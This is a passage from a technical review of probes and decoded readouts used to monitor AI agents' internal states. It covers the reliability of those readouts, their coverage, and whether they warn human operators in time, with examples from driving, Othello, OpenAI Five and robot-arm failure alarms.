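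### Changing the world out of the agent's sight

A better test creates a mistake whose content the researcher knows in advance. Psychologists do this in the Sally-Anne test, in which children watch Sally put an object in one place and someone else move it while she is away. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief says she will look where she left it.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) applies the idea to artificial agents by swapping objects during an episode. A swap entirely outside the agent's field of view did not change the agent's internal state or policy at the next step. The agent kept acting as if the objects were where it had last seen them.

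A researcher could test a readout by training the probe on ordinary episodes, then moving an object the agent has seen but can no longer see. The agent should head for the object's old location, and the readout should show the object there. When the agent finds that location empty, its behaviour and the readout should change together. The readout has failed if it gives the object's most common location instead, or if the agent goes somewhere other than the location shown.

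A readout can pass the simplest version too easily, because if the agent receives no sign of the change, its activations stay the same, and so does any readout computed from them. The harder version gives the agent a faint clue, such as a glimpse of the object at the edge of the image. If the agent still goes to the old place but the readout moves to the new one, the probe has used evidence that the agent ignored. None of the driving and robot studies described earlier ran this test.

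Research on hidden objects suggests that it matters which part of a model is read. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examines V-JEPA 2, a video model with an encoder that represents the visible parts of a scene and a predictor that fills in the missing parts. After an object disappeared from view, the probability that it was present, as decoded from the predictor, fell below chance within about a quarter of a second in all three sizes of the model tested. In one of them it fell from 0.92 to 0.00. A readout from the encoder still identified the object's presence perfectly. An operator who watched only the encoder would believe that the system was still tracking the object, even though the predictor had lost it.

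The readout also depends on the strength of the probe. *Grid or Nodes?* (2026) compares two probes on a model that tracks moving blocks. The probes agreed about blocks in view. A probe with about seven million weights found 89% of the hidden blocks, while one that read only the memory stored for each cell found 66%. The larger probe combined information from several cells, so it may have computed part of its answer instead of reading it from the model.

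Researchers can also change the labels used to train the probe. *Stories in Space* (2026) trains probes to predict the beliefs that a language model expresses, right or wrong, instead of the facts. A driving network cannot answer questions, but its behaviour could supply similar labels. For example, if a robot searches the left-hand drawer, the label would be "left" wherever the object is.

An agent's behaviour can also be used to check a readout. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies language-model agents that hold on to old beliefs after new observations contradict them. The researchers took their readout from the agent's answers to questions about an object, rather than from its activations, and compared each answer with the agent's written reasoning at the next step. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the reasoning implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". This directly measures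 how well the readout matches the agent's stated reasoning, but not how well it matches the agent's actions.

### When conditions change

Agents tend to make more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. One of Balogh and Jelasity's best chess networks made an illegal move in 39% of games against their strongest opponent when the games began with familiar openings, and in 86% when they began with 60 random moves. A probe may fail in the same conditions, when the operator most needs it. Training a probe only on successful episodes also gives it few examples of mistakes.

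When a readout is wrong, the cause is often that the relation between the activations and the fact has changed. For example, a pedestrian probe that really detects the stripes of a crossing would miss pedestrians elsewhere. The activations may still encode the fact in some other way.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds this pattern in probes that judge whether a language model's answers are correct. The probes could partly separate correct from incorrect answers when their training and test data came from the same source, but largely lost this ability when they had been trained on a different task. New probes trained on each task still worked, so the information was still present. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports a similar drop for robots. In one comparison, the first guess at the kind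 of failure was right 41.0% of the time on familiar tasks and 27.2% on new ones.

Some probes hold up better when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* reports that a probe fitted once still detected errors better than the model's own confidence after each of three changes, which were new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interfering items. This was true in all six models tested. The task itself stayed the same, which may explain why the probe held up better.

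### When the network changes

Retraining an agent can break a probe without harming the agent. Suppose a network encodes a cyclist's presence as (1, 0) and absence as (0, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If further training changes the code for presence to (0, 1), the later layers can adapt, but the old probe will always read 0 and indicate that no cyclist is present, even when one is.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a network that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also finds that probes on language models perform worse after the models are trained further, and that fitting new probes recovers most of the loss. The loss depended on the update. Privacy training hurt the probes for private information most, while safety training left the probe for refusals comparatively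 stable.

By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work after distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, even though the model's activations shift. An operator therefore cannot assume either way whether a probe still works after an update.

There is a cheap repair. The engineer runs the old and new networks on the same inputs and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones,

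h(old) ≈ A h(new) + c

then applies the old probe to the result. This needs no labels, and in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* it restored the probes in all nine cases tested. But the repair only restores the probe's access to what the network stores. The retrained network may make different mistakes from the old one, and a map fitted to ordinary inputs gives no assurance about those. After every update, engineers would have to repeat the tests in which they know what the agent has got wrong.

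## How much of the world does the readout cover?

Suppose a driving network's display shows nearby cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, but nothing about ice on the road. The network may never have stored whether the road is icy, and then engineers would have to change its training or its sensors. It may store the fact in a form the probe misses, as the Othello network did when researchers looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours". Or there may be no probe for ice because nobody thought to label the recordings for it.

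An operator looking at the display cannot tell these gaps apart, and a failed probe does not always let an engineer distinguish them either. It is therefore unclear whether sighted navigation agents lack an internal floor plan, and whether blind ones forget their detours.

### What an agent has reason to store

Training by reward favours storing a fact only if the fact will improve some action. For example, a delivery robot might pass a notice saying which of two lifts is out of order, then travel down a long corridor to reach them. In the corridor, the best action is "forward" whichever lift works, but at the end the robot must turn left for one lift and right for the other. Reward therefore favours remembering the notice, even though the robot's behaviour in the corridor wouldn't show that it had. Reward doesn't favour remembering the notice if a second one hangs beside the lifts, and it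 never favours remembering the colour of the paper.

In general, an agent can treat two world states as the same without losing reward if one plan for the rest of the task, including how to respond to later observations, is best from both.

The same applies to networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. Any column with space is a legal move, so all boards without a full column have the same legal moves, although those moves may differ later in the game. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. A near-perfect record of legal moves can therefore be very weak evidence that a network tracks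 the state.

Training sometimes leaves an agent with information it has no reason to keep. For example, the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next symbol. Training also sometimes fails to produce what the agent needs.

### When reward fails to teach the state

Allchin tested how often reward alone makes an agent track a hidden state that the reward depends on. The hidden state belongs to an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input symbol moves it between them. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. Its reward is 1 if the machine finishes in an accepted state and 0 otherwise.

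In the parity task, the machine accepts a sequence with an even number of 1s. In the counting tasks, it reads the symbols as a binary number and accepts multiples of k, so the state is the remainder after division by k. Other tasks require the sequence to end in a particular way, or are modeled on office workflows.

Allchin calculates the best achievable success rate V from state q with r steps left by working backwards from the end:

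V(q, r) = c · max V(q′, r − 1) + (1 − c) · average V(q′, r − 1)

Here c is the chance that the agent controls a step, and q′ is the state that follows each possible symbol. In the parity task, the agent can always win if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the best rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 67% of the best rate.

For comparison, Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network directly on the true states. It identified them with 100% accuracy, even in sequences four times as long as those it was trained on. The network was therefore capable of representing the state, so any shortfall when it was trained with reward was a failure of learning.

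With a simple training method, the parity agent did no better than random play, and a linear probe recovered almost no information about the state. Five times as much training changed neither result. On multiples of 3, the extra training raised the reward from 51% to 95% of the best, and it raised the probe's gain over guessing the most common state from 2 to 34 percentage points. The table gives results for a stronger training method. Its last column compares the probe's gain with the gain for agents that also learned to predict the true state.

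| Task | Reward, % of best | Probe's gain, points | Gain as % of comparison agents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 2 | 97 | 26 | 83 |
| Multiples of 3 | 94 | 36 | 99 |
| Multiples of 5 | 72 | 24 | 52 |
| Multiples of 7 | 65 | 30 | 61 |
| Multiples of 9 | 75 | 33 | 55 |
| Multiples of 11 | 46 | 19 | 31 |

For multiples of 5, the recovery score was 0.48.

Low reward did not always mean the state was missing from the agent's activations. When the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gained 62 points although the agent earned only 41% of the best reward. On a barcode checksum, the probe gained only 3 points and the agent fell 82 points short of the best reward. Reward alone would not show that the first agent needs better control and the second needs better memory.

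Allchin also edited the activations along the decoded state's direction. In seven agents that had learned to predict the true state, the edit changed the action as expected in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. In agents trained only on reward to end the sequence in 101, the rate ranged from 4% to 47% across five training runs, and in two of those runs the edit did no better than random edits. The state was readable in these agents too, but some of them may not have used it.

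### A warning before training

Allchin proposes a warning sign that engineers can check before training. The sign is that the system to be tracked is a *permutation automaton*, a machine in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. A lamp with a single push-button is an example. Each press switches the lamp on or off, so its state depends on every press since the start. A valve with separate "open" and "close" commands is easier to track, because the last command determines its state.

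Among 153 randomly generated automata, the recovery score fell below 0.5 for 86 of the 103 permutation automata (83%) and 20 of the 50 others (40%). Being a permutation automaton is therefore a useful warning of poor recovery, but the other automata often fail too. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained, so a nonlinear code missed by the linear probe explains few of them. A second proposed indicator, how far the agent's choices can influence the result, was unreliable. The score also fell below 0.5 for 30 of the 38 permutation automata that should have been easy by this measure.

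The likely explanation is that reward says too little about early actions. In the parity task, one random symbol after the agent's move makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, so the result no longer depends on that move. If the agent's later choices ignore what has happened since, the learning signal for a move s steps before the end is at most proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where σ is the largest share of the difference between states that can survive a random symbol. For parity σ is zero, so with c = 0.5 the limit shrinks about a thousandfold over ten steps. Allchin offers this only as a candidate mechanism, since an agent that reacts to later symbols can escape it.

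These failures would usually be noticed because the agent would also perform poorly. The agent earned at least 85% of the best reward in only 2 of the 106 cases, and the median was 48%. An operator who accepts only agents that perform well is therefore fairly safe from this problem where the reward depends on the state, but good performance doesn't rule the problem out for facts that don't affect the reward.

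Richer observations also helped. On multiples of 5, a small set of baseline runs earned 50% of the best reward, with a probe gain of 17 points. Adding a signal that revealed the state at a tenth of the steps raised the reward to 90% and the probe gain to 38 points. Also training the agent to predict that signal raised them to 93% and 47 points.

The machines are tiny, and the problem may be uncommon in practice. Allchin also derived automata from seven logs of real processes, such as hospital billing and loan applications. None of these automata was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven.

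### Networks that split and merge states

A network can also divide the world differently from the researcher's list. It may split one true state, behaving differently depending on how it reached that state, or merge two states that are separate on the list.

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The researchers then checked whether the network allowed the same continuations, as it should, after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. For pairs of different states, they also checked whether the network distinguished the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

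| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Same state treated alike | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The test of whether a network treats the same state alike is strict, because a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. When the test covered only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100% instead of 50%. But the inconsistencies had practical effects. The shortest-path network normally completed 99% of its routes, but only 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. The random-walk network still completed 97% when half the turns were replaced.

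An operator watching the intersection readout would see the same location after both routes, even though the network accepted a turn after one and rejected it after the other. The readout would be accurate but omit whatever feature of the route caused the difference.

In the same tests, Li and colleagues' Othello network trained on random games treated identical boards alike in 98% of cases, while their network trained on championship games did so in 0%, to the nearest per cent. The board readout therefore covers much more of what determines the moves of the network trained on random games.

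In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at what networks learn easily after their original training. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that organises games by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. The Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 on this measure, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Every kind of network they tested was more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the boards that the networks got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves.

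This fits the argument that training favours only the distinctions a network's output depends on. The network may still represent the rest of the board, since a network can store a fact without using it to learn a new task. These networks were also weaker than the original Othello network, and their first choice of move was legal only about 90% of the time.

### Getting the whole state right

A readout can cover every item on its list and still rarely be right about all of them at once. If each of 64 squares is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole board is right

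0.99^64 ≈ 0.53

or 53% of the time. Errors need not be independent. If they all fell on the same few boards, 99% of boards would be right. If no board ever had more than one error, only 36% would be. The accuracy per square cannot show where in this range a readout falls.

*R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) reports both figures for programs that read a chess position from an image. These programs fill in the same kind of board as a probe does, though they don't read activations.

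| Program | Squares right | Boards right if errors were independent | Boards right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own | 99.57% | 76% | 76.6% |
| Chesscog | 99.77% | 86% | 93.9% |

Errors by the paper's own program look almost independent, with 1.2 wrong squares on each wrong board. Chesscog's errors cluster, with about 2.4. For the same number of wrong squares, clustering gives the operator fewer wrong boards, but each one has more errors.

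*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a linear probe that gets 99.4% of squares right for the Othello network. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get 68% of boards fully correct. The true figure is probably higher, because one move can flip a whole line of discs and the probe may miss several together.

Small errors also accumulate over a game. When Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games, its error rate was about 0.2% per move, but 115 of the games contained an illegal move.

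### Finding variables without labels

All the probes so far need someone to name the variable first. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Gagvani and colleagues used on a driving planner, need no labels and might find variables that nobody thought of.

Researchers can check these lists of features on board games, where they know many of the facts that a good list should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess network and as many on an Othello network. Some features marked a particular piece on a particular square. Others marked a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, which a probe for individual squares would not detect. Many marked only surface details of the input, such as a certain symbol.

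To score an autoencoder, the researchers took the features that indicated a board fact with at least 95% precision and rebuilt the board from them. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on eight types of autoencoder for the Othello network and got F1 scores from 0.464 to 0.938. An earlier attempt they cite found only 9 of 180 board features. A list of discovered features can therefore omit facts that a simple probe trained on labelled data recovers almost perfectly.

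The scores also cover only facts that the researchers listed, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature for something nobody anticipated does not raise the score. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports features for the current move, the board, empty squares and legal moves, but earlier researchers had already found all these kinds of fact using labels. This is good evidence that the method works, but not that it can find facts for which researchers have no labels.

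Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went further and searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each comparison they looked for a direction v, using as few activations as possible, for which

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every move along the lines, where z is the list of activations. If AlphaZero preferred the line because it avoided something, they reversed the inequality.

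The researchers tested each of these directions by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. A comparison with human games then removed 27.1% of the remainder as not new, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

Four grandmasters then studied example positions, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of the same kind. The method can therefore find concepts that no one had labelled and that experts can learn. But it produces a direction and some examples without naming the concept, and it took some of the best players in the world to understand them. The concepts also concern plans, since AlphaZero already receives the board as input. Schut and colleagues note that their linear method may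 miss concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

An operator may not need to know what an unlisted problem is, only that there is one. Cao and colleagues built an alarm of this kind for illegal Othello moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next,

d(t) = |z(t) − z(t − 1)|

and compares this with the usual shift at that point in legal games. Illegal moves tend to produce smaller shifts. The alarm needs examples of normal play but no labels for the board or the rules. At its best setting it caught 66% of illegal moves and also flagged about 32% of legal ones, far too many for routine use. Reading the shift from an autoencoder's features improved the detector's ranking score from 0.68 to 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on labelled illegal moves scored 0.94.

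### Compared with a diagnosis engine

Livingstone covered every component in its model and nothing else, so engineers could tell from the model what it covered. A list of the variables that probes decode is less informative because it does not show whether the agent stores each one.

A probe always returns an answer, even if the agent stores nothing about the variable. An ice probe trained on a network that ignores ice would usually answer "no ice", the most common answer, and would be right on most days. The operator would see a complete display, but the ice entry would carry no information. Engineers should therefore test each entry separately against the baselines and show "unknown" for any entry that does no better.

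## Does the readout come early enough to act on?

Even a complete and faithful readout is useless to an operator if it arrives too late. Suppose a cyclist begins to turn across the path of an automated car. The driving network may need several images before its activations represent the turn. The probe then computes its output, and the person in the driver's seat has to notice the warning, understand it and act. The warning helps only if

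d(agent) + d(probe) + d(person) < T

where the terms on the left are the delays of the agent, the probe and the person, and T is the time from the first sign of the turn to the last moment when braking or steering can prevent a collision.

If the network takes 0.5 seconds, the probe 0.0001 seconds and the driver 2.7 seconds, the total is 3.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 45 metres in that time. A faster probe would save almost no time, so any useful reduction has to come from the network or the driver.

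### How long people take

The best evidence on how long the person takes to respond comes from drivers who take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time was measured from the request or hazard until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so part of the variation reflects how much time drivers had, not how much they needed.

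Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers responded 1.4 seconds faster to an audible request than to a purely visual one. A readout that changes silently on a screen could therefore delay a response by far more time than the probe takes to run.

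Drivers are not yet in full control when they first touch the brake. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found that studies recommend 5 to 15 seconds of warning. On average, the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer than the takeover. Some drivers take much longer than the mean, so a warning timed for the average driver gives them too little time. But drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm.

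Drivers need even longer to understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning and most safely with 7, but were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30. An operator who has to interpret a decoded state rather than just brake probably needs closer to 16 to 30 seconds.

Probes gave about one second of warning before simulated collisions, which is too short for a person by any of these standards, although an automatic brake could use it. Cars already on the road can give even less warning. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

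### Decoding plans in OpenAI Five

Decoding what the agent expects to happen is one way to gain time. OpenAI tried this with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five controls each of its heroes with a separate copy of one recurrent network, and each copy has its own memory.

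In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small nonlinear decoders to forecast events from this memory. The decoders predicted which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy, which buildings the hero's team would lose, where the hero would go, and the hero's future gold, kills and deaths. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes two more decoders, which predict the chance of winning and each hero's final wealth rank within the team.

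For an event such as the fall of a tower, the label y at step t is

y(t) = max(γ · y(t + 1), x(t))

where x(t) is 1 if the event is about to happen and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 at the event and gets slightly smaller with each step before it. The agent acts 7.5 times a second, so the label is 0.78 half a minute before the event, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 a minute and a half before. For rewards such as gold, which add up, the rule is

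y(t) = γ · y(t + 1) + x(t)

OpenAI trained the agent on 34-second slices of games, and the tower often fell after the slice had ended. In those cases, the label was the decoder's own output at the end of the slice, discounted for the time remaining. If the slice ends in ten seconds and the output there is 0.60, the label now is 0.92 × 0.60, or 0.55. Over many games, information about the event spreads back to earlier and earlier slices.

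This kind of label combines how likely an event is with how soon it will come. An output of 0.47 could mean that an attack is certain in 90 seconds or that there is a 60% chance of one in 30 seconds, and an operator might respond differently in each case. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as calibrated probabilities.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. They recorded when a decoder first correctly predicted that a building would fall, and reported evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Decoders gave longer warnings when they read later versions of the agent, which suggests that training put the information in the activations. But the study includes no decoder on the raw observations, so it is unclear how much a viewer could have guessed from where the heroes were heading. The earliest correct forecast is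 also a generous measure, because it does not show whether the forecast stayed correct until the building fell.

A warning of 30 to 90 seconds gives a person enough time to understand the situation as well as react. It is much longer than the warning in driving, partly because a team needs time to gather and walk to a tower. Many of the forecasts also concern the agent's own plans, which its memory can contain well before anything happens on the map.

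### The matches against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The Register (2019) reported that the bots announced an 80% chance of winning within minutes of the start. The estimate fell about five minutes into the game, when OG killed three of the bots' heroes in quick succession, and reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had done the same to OG.

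OpenAI had tried such displays the year before. At a match in August 2018, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% after the teams had chosen their heroes, and it won. Human observers had thought the teams were about even. OpenAI (2018) also published a video in which highlighted boxes mark where one hero would be six seconds later.

For the OG games, Raiman and colleagues drew lines on the map. A red line ran from a hero to any enemy building the decoder predicted the hero would attack within 60 seconds, and a green line ran to the area it predicted the hero would reach. When several red lines met at one tower, a viewer could see an attack forming. In the first game, the lines pointed to towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team destroyed them. OpenAI released replays that include the forecasts.

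The forecasts often failed when OG responded. In the second game, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of OG's base, then dropped the prediction when an OG hero came to defend it. Berner and colleagues also describe two heroes who began attacking a tower in the first game. The forecasts that they would help destroy it rose, then fell to zero when OG chased them away. Half a minute later, the minor units that fight for each side without a player destroyed the tower anyway. In another scene, a hero escaped after the decoder had predicted its death.

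These forecasts did not match what happened in the game, but some may have correctly described the agent's plan before OG moved and the plan changed. An operator should therefore treat a decoded plan as the agent's current intention. If the plan can change in the last few seconds, the operator has less usable warning than the full 30 to 90 seconds.

OpenAI also used two of these readouts to make game decisions. Before the first OG game, a drafting program used the win forecast to compare possible line-ups and choose OpenAI Five's heroes. During games, a hand-written script used the forecast of each hero's final wealth to decide which heroes should buy the items the team shares. The lines on the map were for viewers, and Raiman and colleagues did not measure whether a viewer could have used the extra time.

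### Failure alarms for robot arms

A robot arm can drop a cup in a fraction of a second, so several groups have trained probes to detect when a task is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the last-layer activations of a VLA to a small network that outputs a failure score. It trains the network on successful and failed runs, and labels every step of a failed run "failure", including steps before anything has gone wrong.

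On simulated tasks left out of training, the better version of SAFE scored 78 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, where guessing scores 50. The best other method scored 74. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, while methods that compare ten possible actions made the VLAs about 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

The ranking uses the highest failure score in the whole run, so an alarm after the cup has hit the floor counts as much as one before. *SAFE* also reports how far into a run the alarm comes and compares this with failure times that people marked by hand. The comparison suggests that some alarms come early. But in the two failed real-robot runs the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

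In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla looked for signs of failure in π0.5 by fitting probes for the direction of the robot's movement and the state of its gripper. The direction probe's confidence predicted failure best. This gives an engineer slightly more information than a failure score alone. But they summarised each run as a whole, so their result does not show whether the sign appears early enough to stop the robot.

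### Training on the moments before a failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky and colleagues trained a probe called VLA-TuG to flag failures before they happened, and tested it against the time each failure began.

They define this onset as the earliest point at which the mistake becomes apparent or, if the robot is merely stuck, the point at which a person would step in. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark the onset from video. The probe's training label is 1 for every step of a failed run up to the onset and 0 for every step of a successful run. They left out steps after the onset because they reasoned that a probe trained on steps in which a cup is already lying on the floor would learn to recognise failures instead of predicting them.

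VLA-TuG averages the VLA's activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, which gives 6,144 numbers per step. A small recurrent network processes them step by step, so the failure score can depend on earlier steps as well as the current one.

The researchers measure early detection by plotting the share of failed runs with an alarm at or before the onset against the share of successful runs with any alarm. Varying the alarm threshold traces a curve, and the score is the area under it up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, scaled so that a perfect probe scores 100. A probe that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20. The table compares VLA-TuG with the recurrent version of SAFE, which the researchers retrained on the same activations.

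| Test | VLA-TuG, trained tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, trained tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar parts | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, a whole new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
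| Real robot arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Both probes lose much of their advantage over guessing when the task is new. VLA-TuG falls from 67.8 to 39.0 when the robot has to use a skill, such as pushing a button, that was missing from the probe's training data. On the real arm it scores 25.8 on a new task, barely above the 20 for random flags.

The choice of labels matters most for new skills. When the researchers trained the same probe on every step of failed runs, as SAFE does, its score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the same change made little difference.

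The probe can raise an early alarm in this test without detecting any sign of trouble. A failed run is labeled 1 from the first step, so the probe can score well by learning which tasks the robot usually fails. A comparison probe that saw only the first step of each run would show how much of the score comes from this, but the paper does not include one. The paper also reports the share of failures caught before the onset, but not how long before. An alarm one step ahead therefore counts the same as one ten seconds ahead, although a person could use only the second.

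The probe itself adds very little delay, since VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor. In the LIBERO-X tests, one call to the VLA takes 54 milliseconds and produces eight movements, which last 400 milliseconds, so the probe finishes well before the robot has carried them out. But the VLA receives a camera image only once per call. If a cup slips just after that image is taken, the activations cannot reflect it for about 400 milliseconds.

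### Do the promised error rates hold?

An operator also needs to know how often the alarm will be wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues choose the alarm threshold on a separate set of runs so that, with 90% confidence, false alarms stay below one limit and early detections stay above another. If no threshold meets both limits, the method gives no guarantee.

They repeated this 14 times on LIBERO-X, splitting the data differently each time. In seven of the 14 repetitions, the method could guarantee catching at least 35% of failures early with at most 20% false alarms. On tasks from training, both guarantees held in all seven. On new tasks, the false-alarm guarantee held in five of the seven and the early-detection guarantee in four.

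With false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, between four and seven of the 14 repetitions had no guarantee. Among the rest, the false-alarm rate on new tasks stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of repetitions, and the rate of early detection met its guarantee in 57% to 90%. With a limit of 10%, the method could not guarantee even a 10% rate of early detection in half of the repetitions. Part of the reason is that each repetition had fewer than 100 successful runs for setting the threshold.

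On new tasks, a standard method that controls only false alarms stayed within limits of 15% or more in at most 21% of repetitions. This comparison somewhat favors VLA-TuG, because its figures leave out the repetitions in which it gave no guarantee. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling those used to set the threshold, and new tasks violate that assumption.

### How often is an alarm true?

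As with the Capture the Flag classifier, most alarms can be false if the event is rare. If π is the share of runs that fail, D is the share of failures that the probe catches early and F is the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm, the chance that an alarm is true is

π D / (π D + (1 − π) F)

Suppose that 5% of runs fail, and that the probe catches 80% of failures early but raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail, and the probe catches 40 of them early. The other 950 succeed, but the probe flags 95 of them. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

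The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates. Its last column uses VLA-TuG's average rates on new tasks under the 20% limit, where it caught 37.0% of failures early and raised false alarms in 15.5% of successful runs.

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are true, 80% caught and 10% false alarms | Alarms that are true, VLA-TuG on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 92% | 77% |
| 5% | 30% | 11% |
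| 1% | 7% | 2% |

The first row is close to the conditions of the LIBERO-X test, in which 1,258 of 2,180 runs failed. The researchers calculate that at least 58% to 71% of alarms should be true, depending on the limits chosen, but that figure relies on the high failure rate. A robot reliable enough for a factory would fail far less often, and most of the same probe's alarms would then be false.

At the 10% false-alarm rate, a robot that does 100 tasks a day and fails at 5% of them would raise nine or ten false alarms a day. Livingstone 2 raised two in 143 days. False alarms may be tolerable if the arm only pauses for a second to look again, but much less so if each one calls a person over.

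### What a failure score leaves out

A failure score only predicts whether the task will fail, so it gives much less information than a state estimate. From a score of 0.9, an operator can tell that the robot will probably fail, but not whether it has misjudged where the cup is, reached for the wrong cup or lost its grip. The operator has to work that out from the camera image, which adds to their delay when time is short. Livingstone's alerts listed the components that might have failed, so its operators at least knew where to look.

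An operator also cannot check the score against the scene. If a readout puts the cup 10 centimetres to the left of where it is, anyone watching can see the error and guess that the gripper will miss. With only a score, the operator can either trust the alarm or ignore it, and the table above suggests that ignoring it would often be right.

VLA-TuG partly explains its alarms by also predicting the kind of failure, such as a wrong object, a failed grasp or a stuck robot. When the skill was new, its top prediction at the time of the alarm was right 20.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing, and its top three predictions included the right answer 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9%. These figures give each kind of failure equal weight. An operator who relied on the top prediction would usually prepare for the wrong failure.

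A failure score does not require anyone to list the variables in advance or label the position of every object, and it can respond to problems that no state probe covers. It can also trigger an automatic response, which removes the delay of waiting for a person to react. Podolinsky and colleagues show a simulated robot that is about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a rack. The alarm pauses the robot, a simple rule moves the gripper towards the correct side, and the robot finishes the task. They present this as a demonstration and do not report how often such corrections work or spoil a run that would have succeeded.

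## Can operators work with a decoded state?

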